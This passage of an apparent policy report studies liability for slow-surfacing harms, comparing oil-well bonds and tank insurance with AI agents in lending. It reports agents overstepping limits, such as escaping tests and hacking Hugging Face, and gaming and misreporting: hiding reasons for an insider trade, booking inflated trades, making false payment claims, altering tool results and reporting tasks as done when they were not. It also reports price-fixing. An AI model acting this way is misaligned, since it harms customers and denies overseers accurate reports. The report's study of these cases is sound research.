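
### What bonds did in Texas

The best evidence on bonds comes from Texas oil and gas. Operators are supposed to plug a well with cement when it stops producing, because an unplugged well can leak oil, salt water and methane. If an operator goes out of business first, the well is orphaned and the state becomes responsible for it. A 2001 Texas law required every operator to post a bond or provide similar security. An operator with ten wells or fewer could meet this requirement with $25,000, and could usually pay a bonding company a yearly premium instead of putting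 up the cash.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) compares similar firms in the same month, some with bonds and some without. This was possible because each operator had to comply with the bond rule when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003, and the state had assigned the renewal months long before.

According to estimates in Boomhower's online appendix, 28% of the smallest fifth of operators went out of business in the year the rule took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. The smallest fifth earned less than about $27,000 a year each, so even a modest premium could take much of their profit. The smallest four-fifths also cut production by about 5% once the rule applied to them.

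The number of wells orphaned by operators that left after the change fell from about 16 a month to 3. The number per lease fell by 65% when Boomhower weighted operators by size. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25%. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, notes that the drop in violations came from small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones.

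Well blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes out of control, fell by 69%. This estimate is less certain than the results for orphaned wells. Boomhower could trace each orphaned well to the operator that abandoned it, but he could not reliably match blowouts to operators, so he had to compare the whole state before and after the law. When he used neighbouring Louisiana as a control, the estimated drop in blowouts was 51%.

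The bonds achieved this even though, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021), they covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015. The bonding companies' screening of operators probably mattered as much as the size of the bonds. A company that could lose $25,000 had reason to ask about an operator's finances and safety record, and operators with bad answers had to pay more, find the cash or leave. A small bond might also drive out the worst operators of AI agents if the guarantor inspected each agent first.

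Texas had also blocked one of the ways to avoid liability that Che and Spier describe, in which owners borrow against a firm's assets so that lenders get paid before victims. According to Boomhower's appendix, the state's claim for environmental costs ranks ahead of secured lenders' claims when an oil producer becomes insolvent. Without a similar rule for AI firms, a bond might achieve less, because owners could borrow against everything the bond did not cover.

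### Insurance for leaking fuel tanks

Michigan's move to private insurance for fuel tanks tested what happens when a company has to pay for its own risk. Steel tanks under petrol stations corrode slowly and can contaminate drinking water before anyone notices. In 1988 the EPA required station owners to have at least $1 million of cover for leaks. Many states responded by creating public funds that charged a flat fee, typically $100 a tank, whether the tank was new or rusting. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their public funds.

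Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states.

| State | Leaks a year per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Leaks a year per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal law required safer tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did, or about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At $125,000 per cleanup, the state avoided about $400 million in costs. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so its greater room to improve could explain some of the difference, although its rate fell below Illinois's in most years after the change.

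The insurers' prices gave owners a reason to replace old tanks. One major insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved an owner about $3,300 in premiums and cost about $2,700 because the expense came sooner. Under a public fund, the owner would have paid the $2,700 and saved nothing. Michigan stations replaced or closed old tanks faster, and about half of the state's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout.

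These insurers could price the risk because a tank's age and material predict leaks well. For AI agents, the closest equivalents might be the model version, the agent's spending limit and how often a person reviews its work, but nobody has decades of claims data linking these to losses. Insurance without accurate prices could make careful firms pay for careless ones, as Michigan's old fund did. Trout cites critics who say insurers have in some cases rewarded box-ticking or even encouraged policyholders to hide information.

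Insurance may also reach small firms that other rules miss. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small tank owners can escape fines for leaks through bankruptcy and tend to ignore safety requirements that regulators seldom enforce. An insurer is more likely to check that owners meet those requirements, because it has to pay for leaks.

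### Moving the hazard to someone who cannot pay

A large company can also avoid liability by putting the dangerous work in a separate company with few assets. Akey and Appel studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that made this easier. Before it, some federal appeals courts held a parent company responsible for a subsidiary's cleanup costs if the parent merely had the ability to control it. After the ruling, according to FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*, a parent was directly liable only if it managed or directed operations specifically related to pollution. Otherwise, a claimant had to persuade a court to disregard the legal separation between the two companies, which courts seldom do.

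The ruling changed the law in some regions but made little difference in others, where courts had already applied a narrow test. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two kinds of region, using a sample of almost 7,000 parent companies. Over the next five years, subsidiaries' plants in the affected regions increased their toxic emissions to the ground by 5–9% relative to the others. They also made 15–17% fewer production changes to prevent pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from plants taking less care rather than producing more.

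The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, as the judgment-proof model predicts, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. A later study in the *Strategic Management Journal*, summarised by the Strategic Management Society, found that each extra layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. But companies with dirtier plants may add more layers, so this comparison is weaker evidence of causation.

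*Bestfoods* also gave parent companies a reason to stay out of their subsidiaries' environmental decisions, because getting involved could make them liable. A similar rule for AI would protect a financial group that put its lending agent in a small subsidiary and never asked how the agent worked. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the parent liable for what it could have controlled, as some courts did before *Bestfoods* was decided in 1998.

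Companies can also leave dangerous work to firms they don't own. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that slow harms encourage this more than sudden accidents do, because a long delay gives companies more time and more ways to escape liability. They found that small corporations entered hazardous industries at a higher rate after liability for workplace disease expanded in the early 1970s. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

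That estimate can be challenged because federal rules on workplace safety and pollution also expanded in the 1970s and may have affected small and large firms differently. Counts of new firms also do not show that large companies handed over any work. Small firms could have won the business by charging less, because bankruptcy limits what they would pay for an accident. Victims would be no better off in that case, but a rule against spinning off dangerous work would not help them. Compulsory insurance might.

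Oil wells provide more direct evidence, because researchers can follow a well from one owner to the next. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studies hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. A summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year. Wells with little revenue left changed hands more often, usually passing to a smaller firm. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later than those that had not.

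Some of these sales make economic sense, since a small firm with low costs can keep a weak well producing for longer. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production, but they were also especially unlikely to be plugged once they stopped producing. In one Colorado sale reported by High Country News, a company bought 110 wells that would cost at least $9.6 million to clean up, and had plugged none of them by the time of the report.

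The number of orphaned wells has continued to grow. Texas had about 8,300 in March 2025, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Republican effort to set deadlines to plug orphan wells in Texas* (2025). Louisiana had 2,800 in 2013 and 4,800 in 2024, and Oil & Gas Watch has since reported 6,598. The country has about 2.1 million abandoned, unplugged wells, many older than any bonding rule. Plugging one typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the NBER summary.

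Most bonds are too small for these costs. In *Managing Environmental Liability*, Ho compared bonds with average plugging costs in 13 states and found that they fell short in 11. A fixed bond also covers a smaller share of the cost as plugging becomes more expensive. In Texas, the energy analyst Trey Cowan found that orphaned wells had become more numerous, deeper and more expensive to plug. In 2025 the state legislature passed a bill requiring operators to plug wells that had been inactive for at least 15 years (The Texas Tribune, 2025), but a small firm may go out of business before then.

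On Resources Radio, Armitage argued for requiring adequate bonds from the start of a well's life, when the original company still has income from it. Texas law also accepts a form of insurance that stays with the well. The policy must be fully prepaid and name someone who agrees to plug that particular well, according to Zwiener's *H.B. No. 3044*, a bill to amend the rules. Prepaid cover for an AI agent would likewise stay in force if the firm that deployed the agent were sold or closed.

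Companies may not need to spin off their agents, because small firms may be using them from the start. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) expect many intermediary firms to obtain agents from a few developers. The companies with the most money would then be one or two contracts away from the customers who suffer losses.

### Fairness, legal costs and small firms

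Retroactive liability seems unfair to a company that followed every rule when it buried its waste, and it cannot make anyone more careful about something they did 30 years ago. Defenders usually reply that someone has to pay for the cleanup, and the company at least saved money by disposing of its waste cheaply. This is less convincing when the shareholders who benefited have sold their shares, or when a company that contributed a few drums pays for the whole site. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made a company pay for the health care of miners it had employed decades earlier, although lower courts have continued to uphold CERCLA. Lawmakers can largely avoid this problem with AI agents by setting the rules before most of the harm occurs.

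High legal costs are a stronger objection. In *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), Acton and Dixon of RAND found that 88% of insurers' spending on Superfund claims went to legal and other transaction costs, mostly disputes over whether their old policies applied. For large industrial companies, the figure was 21%. Joint and several liability adds to these costs because whoever pays first then sues the other liable parties. Nuclear law avoids much of this by directing claims to the plant's operator.

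Money set aside in advance can also reduce disputes. Yin, Kunreuther and White explain that lawsuits over fuel leaks depended on rival experts in geology and disease, and were too slow when a leak was spreading. The 1988 rules therefore specified who had to report a leak, how to clean it up and where the money would come from. A fixed refund formula based on an AI agent's records could reduce disputes in the same way, though customers with unusual losses would receive too little.

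Financial requirements do drive out small firms, as happened in Texas, but larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production there. Some of the lost output may also have been worth less than the damage it caused. In Michigan, petrol stations closed at almost the same rate as in Illinois, probably because insurance at $1,000 to $3,000 a year was small compared with what most of them earned. A requirement based on risk therefore need not close many businesses if careful firms can meet it cheaply. Small AI firms with no track record might find that harder than petrol stations did.

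A bond can also be too large. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) examined federal spending in six states and found that the costs of plugging most wells exceeded the benefits, although choosing the wells better could reverse this. Boomhower's rough estimate of the damage from an average orphaned well was much higher, at about $120,000, but most of that came from a small, uncertain chance of contaminating drinking water. If the low estimates are right, bonds that cover the full cost of plugging would make some operators spend more on prevention than it is worth. An AI firm could also overspend on prevention if regulators based its bond on the worst imaginable loss.

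### Evidence in the ground and evidence in a log

Insurance worked in Michigan partly because station owners could not easily hide a leak. The state inspected 30–40% of facilities each year, and an owner who failed to report a suspected leak faced a federal penalty of $11,000 a day. Regulators required a site test when an owner removed a tank. Buyers would normally test the soil too, so a hidden leak lowered the station's sale price. Private insurers could cancel coverage if an owner had concealed an earlier leak.

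The lending firm could delete its logs, close and leave nothing to test. The losses would be spread across 20,000 customers, perhaps in several countries, whereas a landfill or an oil well has a fixed location and usually a registered owner. Regulators could create the same pressure to report by requiring an independent copy of the agent's records and an audit before the firm retired the agent, sold the business or dissolved. Keeping a second copy of a log costs far less than drilling test wells.

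Proving the cause may be harder with agents than with asbestos. A worker with mesothelioma can probably blame asbestos, because few other things cause the disease. A worker with lung cancer who also smoked has a weaker case. Most of the lending firm's customers would have a similarly weak case, since people take out expensive loans for many reasons. But if thousands of similar customers received the same unsuitable loan in the same week, that pattern could be evidence that the agent was the cause, even if no single loan would be enough to show it.

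Financial losses are easier to repair than illness or poisoned water. A refund with interest five years later can restore most of what a customer lost, unless they also lost their home or business as a result, but no payment can restore the health of a worker with mesothelioma. Pollution law therefore relies heavily on preventing harm and cleaning up sites. For many harms from lending or trading agents, it may be enough to keep money for refunds and the relevant records safe until customers discover the harm.

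## How AI agents have caused losses, in tests and in use

Companies have let AI agents handle money on their own for only a few years, so there is no long record of slow harm like those for asbestos and old oil wells. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers give an agent a business goal and record what it does. There have also been a few real incidents.

### Breaking rules to meet a target

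In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a trader whose manager was pressing for better results. The model made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasons from the manager. Strong prohibitions in its instructions made the deception less common but did not eliminate it.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models do similar things. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 business decisions, such as how much of an asset to buy or what wage to offer, each with a legal or ethical limit. When the models acted, they crossed the limit in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases, depending on the model. In the financial advice and credit tasks, which are closest to the lending case, the range was 6% to 41%.

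In about a third of the cases, the model had only a performance target and no request to break a rule, but it still crossed the limit 10% to 30% of the time. One group of cases tested a cap on how much of a portfolio could go into a single risky asset. All eight models refused when a user asked them to exceed the cap, but two of them exceeded it more than 90% of the time when they had only a target for returns. A lender that tested its agent only by asking it to break rules would miss this problem.

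Ling and colleagues also ran the models for 30 rounds and made the target harder every ten rounds. In the portfolio task, all eight models kept to the cap for the first ten rounds. When the target rose beyond what a lawful trade could achieve, the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. In matched runs where the target stayed the same, no model exceeded the cap. In the wage task, the target eventually fell below the legal minimum wage. Five models then paid illegal wages at least some of the time, while three never did.

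The harder targets were impossible to meet lawfully, so these rates probably overstate what would happen under ordinary ones.

### Profit now and a loss later

The closest test to the lending case is *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA. Six AI agents run the farms, roasters and shops of a simulated coffee trade. The researchers observed no misconduct when the agents only had to maximise profit over 90 days. They then gave the two roasters a 30-day target higher than any model had reached before, and told each agent that it would be replaced if it missed the target.

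In one 30-day run with a target of $8,000 in net income, two firms run by copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, although it had cost about $7. Each firm immediately booked a profit of nearly $12,000. The payments were not due for 90 days, and each firm's accounts listed the coffee it had bought as a $12,000 asset. The loss would appear only when someone used, sold or revalued the coffee after the 30 days had ended. By then, a company that based bonuses on the 30-day profit would already have paid them.

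The two copies made trades like this in all three runs. When the researchers revalued each firm's stock at market prices at the end of the period, the copies made such trades in only one of three runs. But the agents then tried to influence the market price used in the revaluation by holding back sales to shops and trading with each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

These schemes also need a willing partner. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every inflated trade that GPT-6 Astra proposed, while Kimi K3.1 Pro accepted in two of three runs. Each pairing had only three runs, so the exact rates mean little. The lending firm's agent would not need a willing partner, because its customers do not know they are accepting a bad deal.

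### Price-fixing, false claims and refunds

Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run rival machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices after learning they would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

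In a vending test, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It recognised at one point that price-fixing could break US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Over six runs it paid customers only $8.54 in refunds, though that figure is hard to judge without knowing how much it owed them.

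Newer models do not always behave better. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had described that model as better behaved than its predecessors but worse at making money. If better behavior generally came with lower profits, deployers who chose agents by their profits would tend to choose the worse-behaved ones. But in CoffeeBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most and also refused to inflate its sales.

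Agents may also behave differently when they recognise that they are in a simulation. Slides from an Andon Labs talk published by AI Engineer (2026) show Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. Real customers might therefore receive more than $8.54.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails from 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena. The agents were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions did not mention honesty or collusion. The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. About two-thirds of those contained false statements of fact, and about a fifth involved price-fixing. Agents made 137 false claims about payments, each of which they could have checked against their bank records. In 73% of these cases, they had looked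 at the records within the previous simulated day.

It is hard to tell whether the agents were lying or confused. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agent's reasoning for 218 of the misaligned emails, and these confirmed a misaligned intention in only 33. Logs like these would be little help to a claimant who had to prove deliberate deception. Without such proof, the SEC, for example, would usually have five years rather than ten to seek disgorgement.

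Trading algorithms can cause losses without communicating. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several traders had private information about an asset's value. Each trader was a learning algorithm that tried different trades and came to favour the most profitable ones. The algorithms learned to trade less heavily on their information than they would have under full competition. This kept them from competing away much of the profit, so they earned more than they could have by competing.

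Fair Observer describes the two ways this happened. In one, the algorithms learned to punish any trader that departed from the shared strategy, which made departing unprofitable. In the other, they had the same learning biases and so settled on the same cautious strategy. In both cases, the extra profit comes from the investors on the other side of the trades, who have no obvious way to find out.

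Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper describes behaviour without agreement, communication or intent. The dispute is partly about a word, but it affects what victims can recover. If the traders broke no law, a court has no basis for ordering disgorgement, however long investors have to sue. Real markets may also be less prone to the problem. A 2026 study by Keppo and others, cited by Li and colleagues, found that price collusion among AI agents weakens when the agents differ as much as they usually do in practice.

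### Whether a penalty changes the agent or the firm

An agent loses no money when a court fines its deployer. A penalty can affect the agent only through its training or its instructions, and the deployer writes many of the instructions.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how 12 models responded to information about penalties. Each model acted as a purchasing assistant for a company that required large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

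When the instructions contained a firm rule and no mention of a fine, ten of the models complied every time. The researchers then added that a fine of $2,400 was possible but an audit was unlikely. Five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell to 34% and Gemma 4's to 48%. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

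Gemini's results fit the deterrence condition, in which a firm compares its gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the lending firm told such an agent that discovery was only 50% likely and at least five years away, the agent might take more risks with customers. Okamoto and colleagues advise deployers of these models to leave the size of the penalty out of the instructions.

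Under a loosely worded rule with a small fine, telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. But under the same rule, an urgent deadline pushed every model's compliance to 9% or lower.

In CoffeeBench, researchers gave two copies of GPT-6 Astra a revenue target of $20,000, and the pair made inflated trades in all three runs. They made none when the instructions included either of two sentences, one warning that an outside auditor would review every transaction and the other prohibiting such trades as fraud.

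| Instructions to both roasters | Runs with inflated trades | Average revenue of the first roaster | Its average net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue target only | 3 of 3 | $34,514 | $187 |
| Target and audit warning | 0 of 3 | $17,252 | −$2,065 |
| Target and fraud prohibition | 0 of 3 | $17,394 | −$3,896 |

The first roaster missed its target on average with either sentence. A deployer that cares only about the target therefore has a reason to leave both sentences out, unless it expects to pay for the harm. Liability can give the deployer a reason to include one, even if the agent is indifferent to punishment.

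Punishing agents directly has had mixed results. In one type of experiment, players contribute to a common fund and can pay to penalise those who contribute little. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered AI agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites a simulation in which agents committed fewer crimes when they perceived the punishment as harsher, but its own experiments supported preventing violations over punishing them.

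Logs can still help enforce a penalty against the firm. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations and found that in 96% of them the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking. An auditor who read those logs in the first year would have found most violations without waiting for a customer to complain.

### Known incidents

The best-known incidents so far have little in common with the lending case. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* mentions the Replit coding agent that deleted a customer's database, and an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw that deleted a Meta researcher's emails. Tucker (2026) describes in *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, Meta and Google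 have since reported break-ins by their own models during tests.

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed someone else.

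| Incident | Date of the act | Date of discovery | Loss | Who gained | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a database | 2025 | Soon afterwards | Data; no published sum | Nobody | The customer, to whom Replit promised a refund |
| OpenClaw agent deletes emails | 2026 | Soon afterwards | Emails | Nobody | The owner of the emails |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | No published sum | Nobody made money | Hugging Face, at least at first |
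| Claude sends a false tip to police | July 2026 | About two months later | No published sum | Nobody | The police, if it cost them time |
| Agent takes a place in a fitness class (alleged) | 2026 | By August 2026 | One place in a class | The agent's user | The person who lost the place |

Only the Hugging Face break-in has led to major legal action. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about it, according to Axios. California sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Criminal charges look less likely. Tucker cites legal experts who think prosecutors would face an extremely high burden, because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to break into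 other companies' systems.

The request to preserve documents matters because agents can tamper with records too. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, the AI evaluators METR and Redwood Research found that in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had altered the results returned by their software tools.

A deployer's contract with its model's developer may limit what it can recover from the developer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from mid-2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the lending firm, whose customers lost $30 million, paid $200,000 a year for its model, such a cap would normally limit its own claim to $200,000.

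### Losses missing from the list

Any list of incidents contains only those that someone has found, so it over-represents harms that surface quickly. Suppose agents caused 200 losses, spread evenly over the past two years. For half of them, the median lag between loss and discovery is one month, and for the other half it is five years, with the chance of discovery constant over time in each group. A list compiled today would include about 94 of the first group and 13 of the second. The median lag among those 13 would be less than seven months, rather than five years, because nobody could yet have found a harm that takes more than two years to surface.

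The type of harm also affects who reports it. The owner of a deleted database will notice when she next needs it and has good reason to complain, while a customer who pays slightly too much interest may never notice. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several of their own incidents, but these happened in tests that earned them nothing. A deployer profiting from a harmful agent would have less reason to report the harm.

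Agents can also hide a problem by reporting that they have finished a task when they have not. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a two-week trial in which they gave agents email accounts and control of their own computers, and asked twenty researchers to try to break the agents. In several cases, an agent's report contradicted the state of its computer, such as when it said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. If the lending agent reported that it had checked whether a loan was suitable, its owners might have no reason to check again.

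Few financial firms have used autonomous agents long enough for slow harms to appear. Better Markets, an advocacy group, cites a British survey from late 2024 in which very few firms used AI fully autonomously. In a later survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 47% of financial institutions were testing agents. If one of those agents arranges a bad loan in 2026 and the loss takes five years to surface, it will appear in 2031.

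### Real cases closer to the lending example

Deployers kept almost no money in the known incidents, so the support for the lending example comes mainly from tests and from the record of other slow harms. A few real cases of automated decisions are more like the lending example, although the systems were less independent than an agent.

Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer he could get a refund under a policy that did not exist. The airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was legally separate and that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. According to Better Markets, a tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The customer discovered the problem as soon as he asked for the refund.

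Pricing software can produce losses that are much harder for customers to see. Fortune (2025) reports that the delivery company Instacart ended a programme that showed different customers different prices for the same item. In an experiment, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports had found nearly 75% of the grocery items on sale at more than one price. A single shopper could not have discovered this because she sees only her own price. Ending such a programme does not return any money to people who paid more. Varying prices is not necessarily unlawful, so these customers may have lost money without having a legal claim.

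In the closest case, families have sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it wrongly denied care to elderly patients by relying on an AI model that it knew had a 90% error rate. According to Better Markets, they also allege that the company counted on patients lacking the knowledge or resources to appeal. An insurer saves money as soon as it wrongly denies a claim, and keeps that money unless the patient challenges the denial.

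The families have not yet proved these claims, but the court has let the case proceed and ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how the algorithm works. That will help the families only as far as the company still has the records. If the 90% figure comes only from denials that patients appealed, it may overstate the error rate, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The patients knew at once that the insurer had refused to pay, even if they did not know why, whereas the lending firm's customers would not know that anything had gone wrong.

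## Prototypes of escrow and automatic payout for AI agents

The families suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to learn how the algorithm works, and they will need a judgment or a settlement to get any money. Several research groups have designed systems that could spare people harmed by AI agents both steps. In these systems, software holds a fee or deposit from the start, records what the agent does, and pays the customer if the record shows a breach of agreed terms. Most use a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party can alter, where programs called smart contracts hold the money and pay it out by fixed rules.

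The designers mostly had in mind failures that are noticed quickly, such as a deleted database or a payment to the wrong account. Their systems would need changes to help someone who discovers a loss five years later.

### Escrow with an underwriter

The Agentic Risk Standard in *Quantifying Trust* separates the agent's fee from the customer's money. Escrow is enough to protect the fee, but an agent that trades or exchanges currency needs the customer's money before anyone can judge its work. The standard therefore lets an underwriter promise, in return for a premium, to replace that money if the job fails.

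In the paper's example, Andy asks his AI assistant to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars by a deadline. The assistant offers a $0.50 fee to a second agent that handles exchanges, which asks for $2 instead, and the assistant accepts. Both agents sign a hash of the terms, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the agreement. The assistant then locks the $2 in escrow.

The exchange agent asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes Andy a premium of $0.20 and requires $1 of collateral from the exchange agent. Once both have paid, the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter approve the release of the $10. The exchange agent changes the money at a bank and submits the receipt.

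An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the exchange succeeded, the agent collects its $2 and gets its $1 collateral back. If the agent sent the $10 to the wrong account, Andy gets the $2 back and claims the $10, $1 from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter. At these prices, the underwriter breaks even if about 2% of such jobs end in a total loss. If the agent refuses to post collateral, the job goes ahead only if Andy signs to accept the whole risk.

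The paper also reports a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. Customers bought cover when the premium was lower than the loss they expected, and riskier agents had to post more collateral. When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and charged exactly the expected loss, customers chose cover for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent, with a final balance of −1,412. Adding a 10% margin to the premium raised the balance to 3,419. When the premium was doubled, customers chose cover for 13% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%.

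A premium equal to the expected loss should break even on average, so the insolvency was probably bad luck in one simulated run. Still, an underwriter with no margin and little capital cannot survive much bad luck. Misjudging the risk did far more damage. An underwriter that recognised no risk charged nothing, attracted customers for 82% of jobs and finished at −67,483. Customers' losses fell by as much as 91% in runs like this, but the simulation assumes that the underwriter keeps paying claims after its money runs out.

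The collateral also prevented 12% to 23% of failures in the runs with accurate risk estimates, because some risky agents would not post it and their jobs never happened. Small bonds had a similar effect on weak oil companies in Texas.

### Deposits behind specific promises

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a system in which a firm makes promises that software can check, deposits money behind each one, and sets the payout for a breach in advance. The lending firm could promise never to arrange a loan whose repayments exceed 40% of the income on file, with a payout of $1,500 if it does. The smart contract stores a hash of the rule, so the firm cannot change it later.

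A customer would receive $1,500 for a breach whether she had lost $4,000 or nothing. A fixed payment is crude, but it helps when the harm comes late. If the firm had promised never to arrange a loan with a low opening rate that later jumps, a customer could claim the payment as soon as she signed one, years before the jump cost her anything.

Agents act through software tools, such as one that sends a payment. The system logs each use of a tool, the result and any permission the user gave. After every entry, it signs a hash of the log so far and sends the signed hash to the customer's software. It also posts hashes to the blockchain at intervals. The firm keeps the log, which may contain private data, but comparing the log with the hashes will reveal any later change to an entry they cover.

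A claim can depend on whether the customer has a copy of the hashes. In one test on a live network, the researchers had the firm delete a forbidden action from its log before posting the log to the blockchain. The claim succeeded only with the customer's signed hash.

To make a claim, a customer posts a bond and names the promise she says the firm broke. The firm has three days to send its log to an independent verifier, which compares the log with the hashes and runs the rule. If the firm broke its promise, the customer gets the payout and her bond back; otherwise, the firm keeps the bond. If the firm sends no log, or a log that doesn't match the hashes, it loses automatically, so it gains nothing by deleting evidence. Filing a claim cost about half a cent in the tests, which would make even a $1,500 loss worth pursuing.

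The researchers tested the rules on 709 runs in which agents had misbehaved. The system detected at least one breach in 63.6% of them. The rate rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed two of the three test environments to log more information in a structured form, such as the user's approval of a particular action.

| Test | Runs with a breach | Detected from original logs | Detected from fuller logs |
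|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that hijack an agent (AgentDojo) | 427 | 93% | Not retested |
| Airline and retail customer service (τ³-bench) | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| Office tasks (ClawsBench) | 8 | 38% | 38% |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The overall rates are probably too optimistic for the lending case. Most runs involved attacks with a definite target, such as sending money to a thief, and a list of permitted recipients catches these easily. Customer service is closer to lending, and there the system missed 40% of the bad runs even with fuller logs. Classifying many of those runs correctly required knowing whether the agent had told a customer something it had no basis for, which a simple rule cannot check. Three AI models labeled the customer service and office runs, and their labels matched those of human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

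False alarms occurred in 6.7% of the 298 runs without a breach, and in 7.4% with fuller logs. In one false alarm, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the message. The system flagged the email because her address was not on the structured list. If 20,000 customers with suitable loans all filed claims and the lending firm's rules had the 7.4% error rate, about 1,500 of them would collect a total of $2.2 million.

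These rates apply only when someone has asked the verifier to check the log. In practice, the customer has to suspect a breach first, so a firm deciding how careful to be would not use 79.8% as its chance of discovery.
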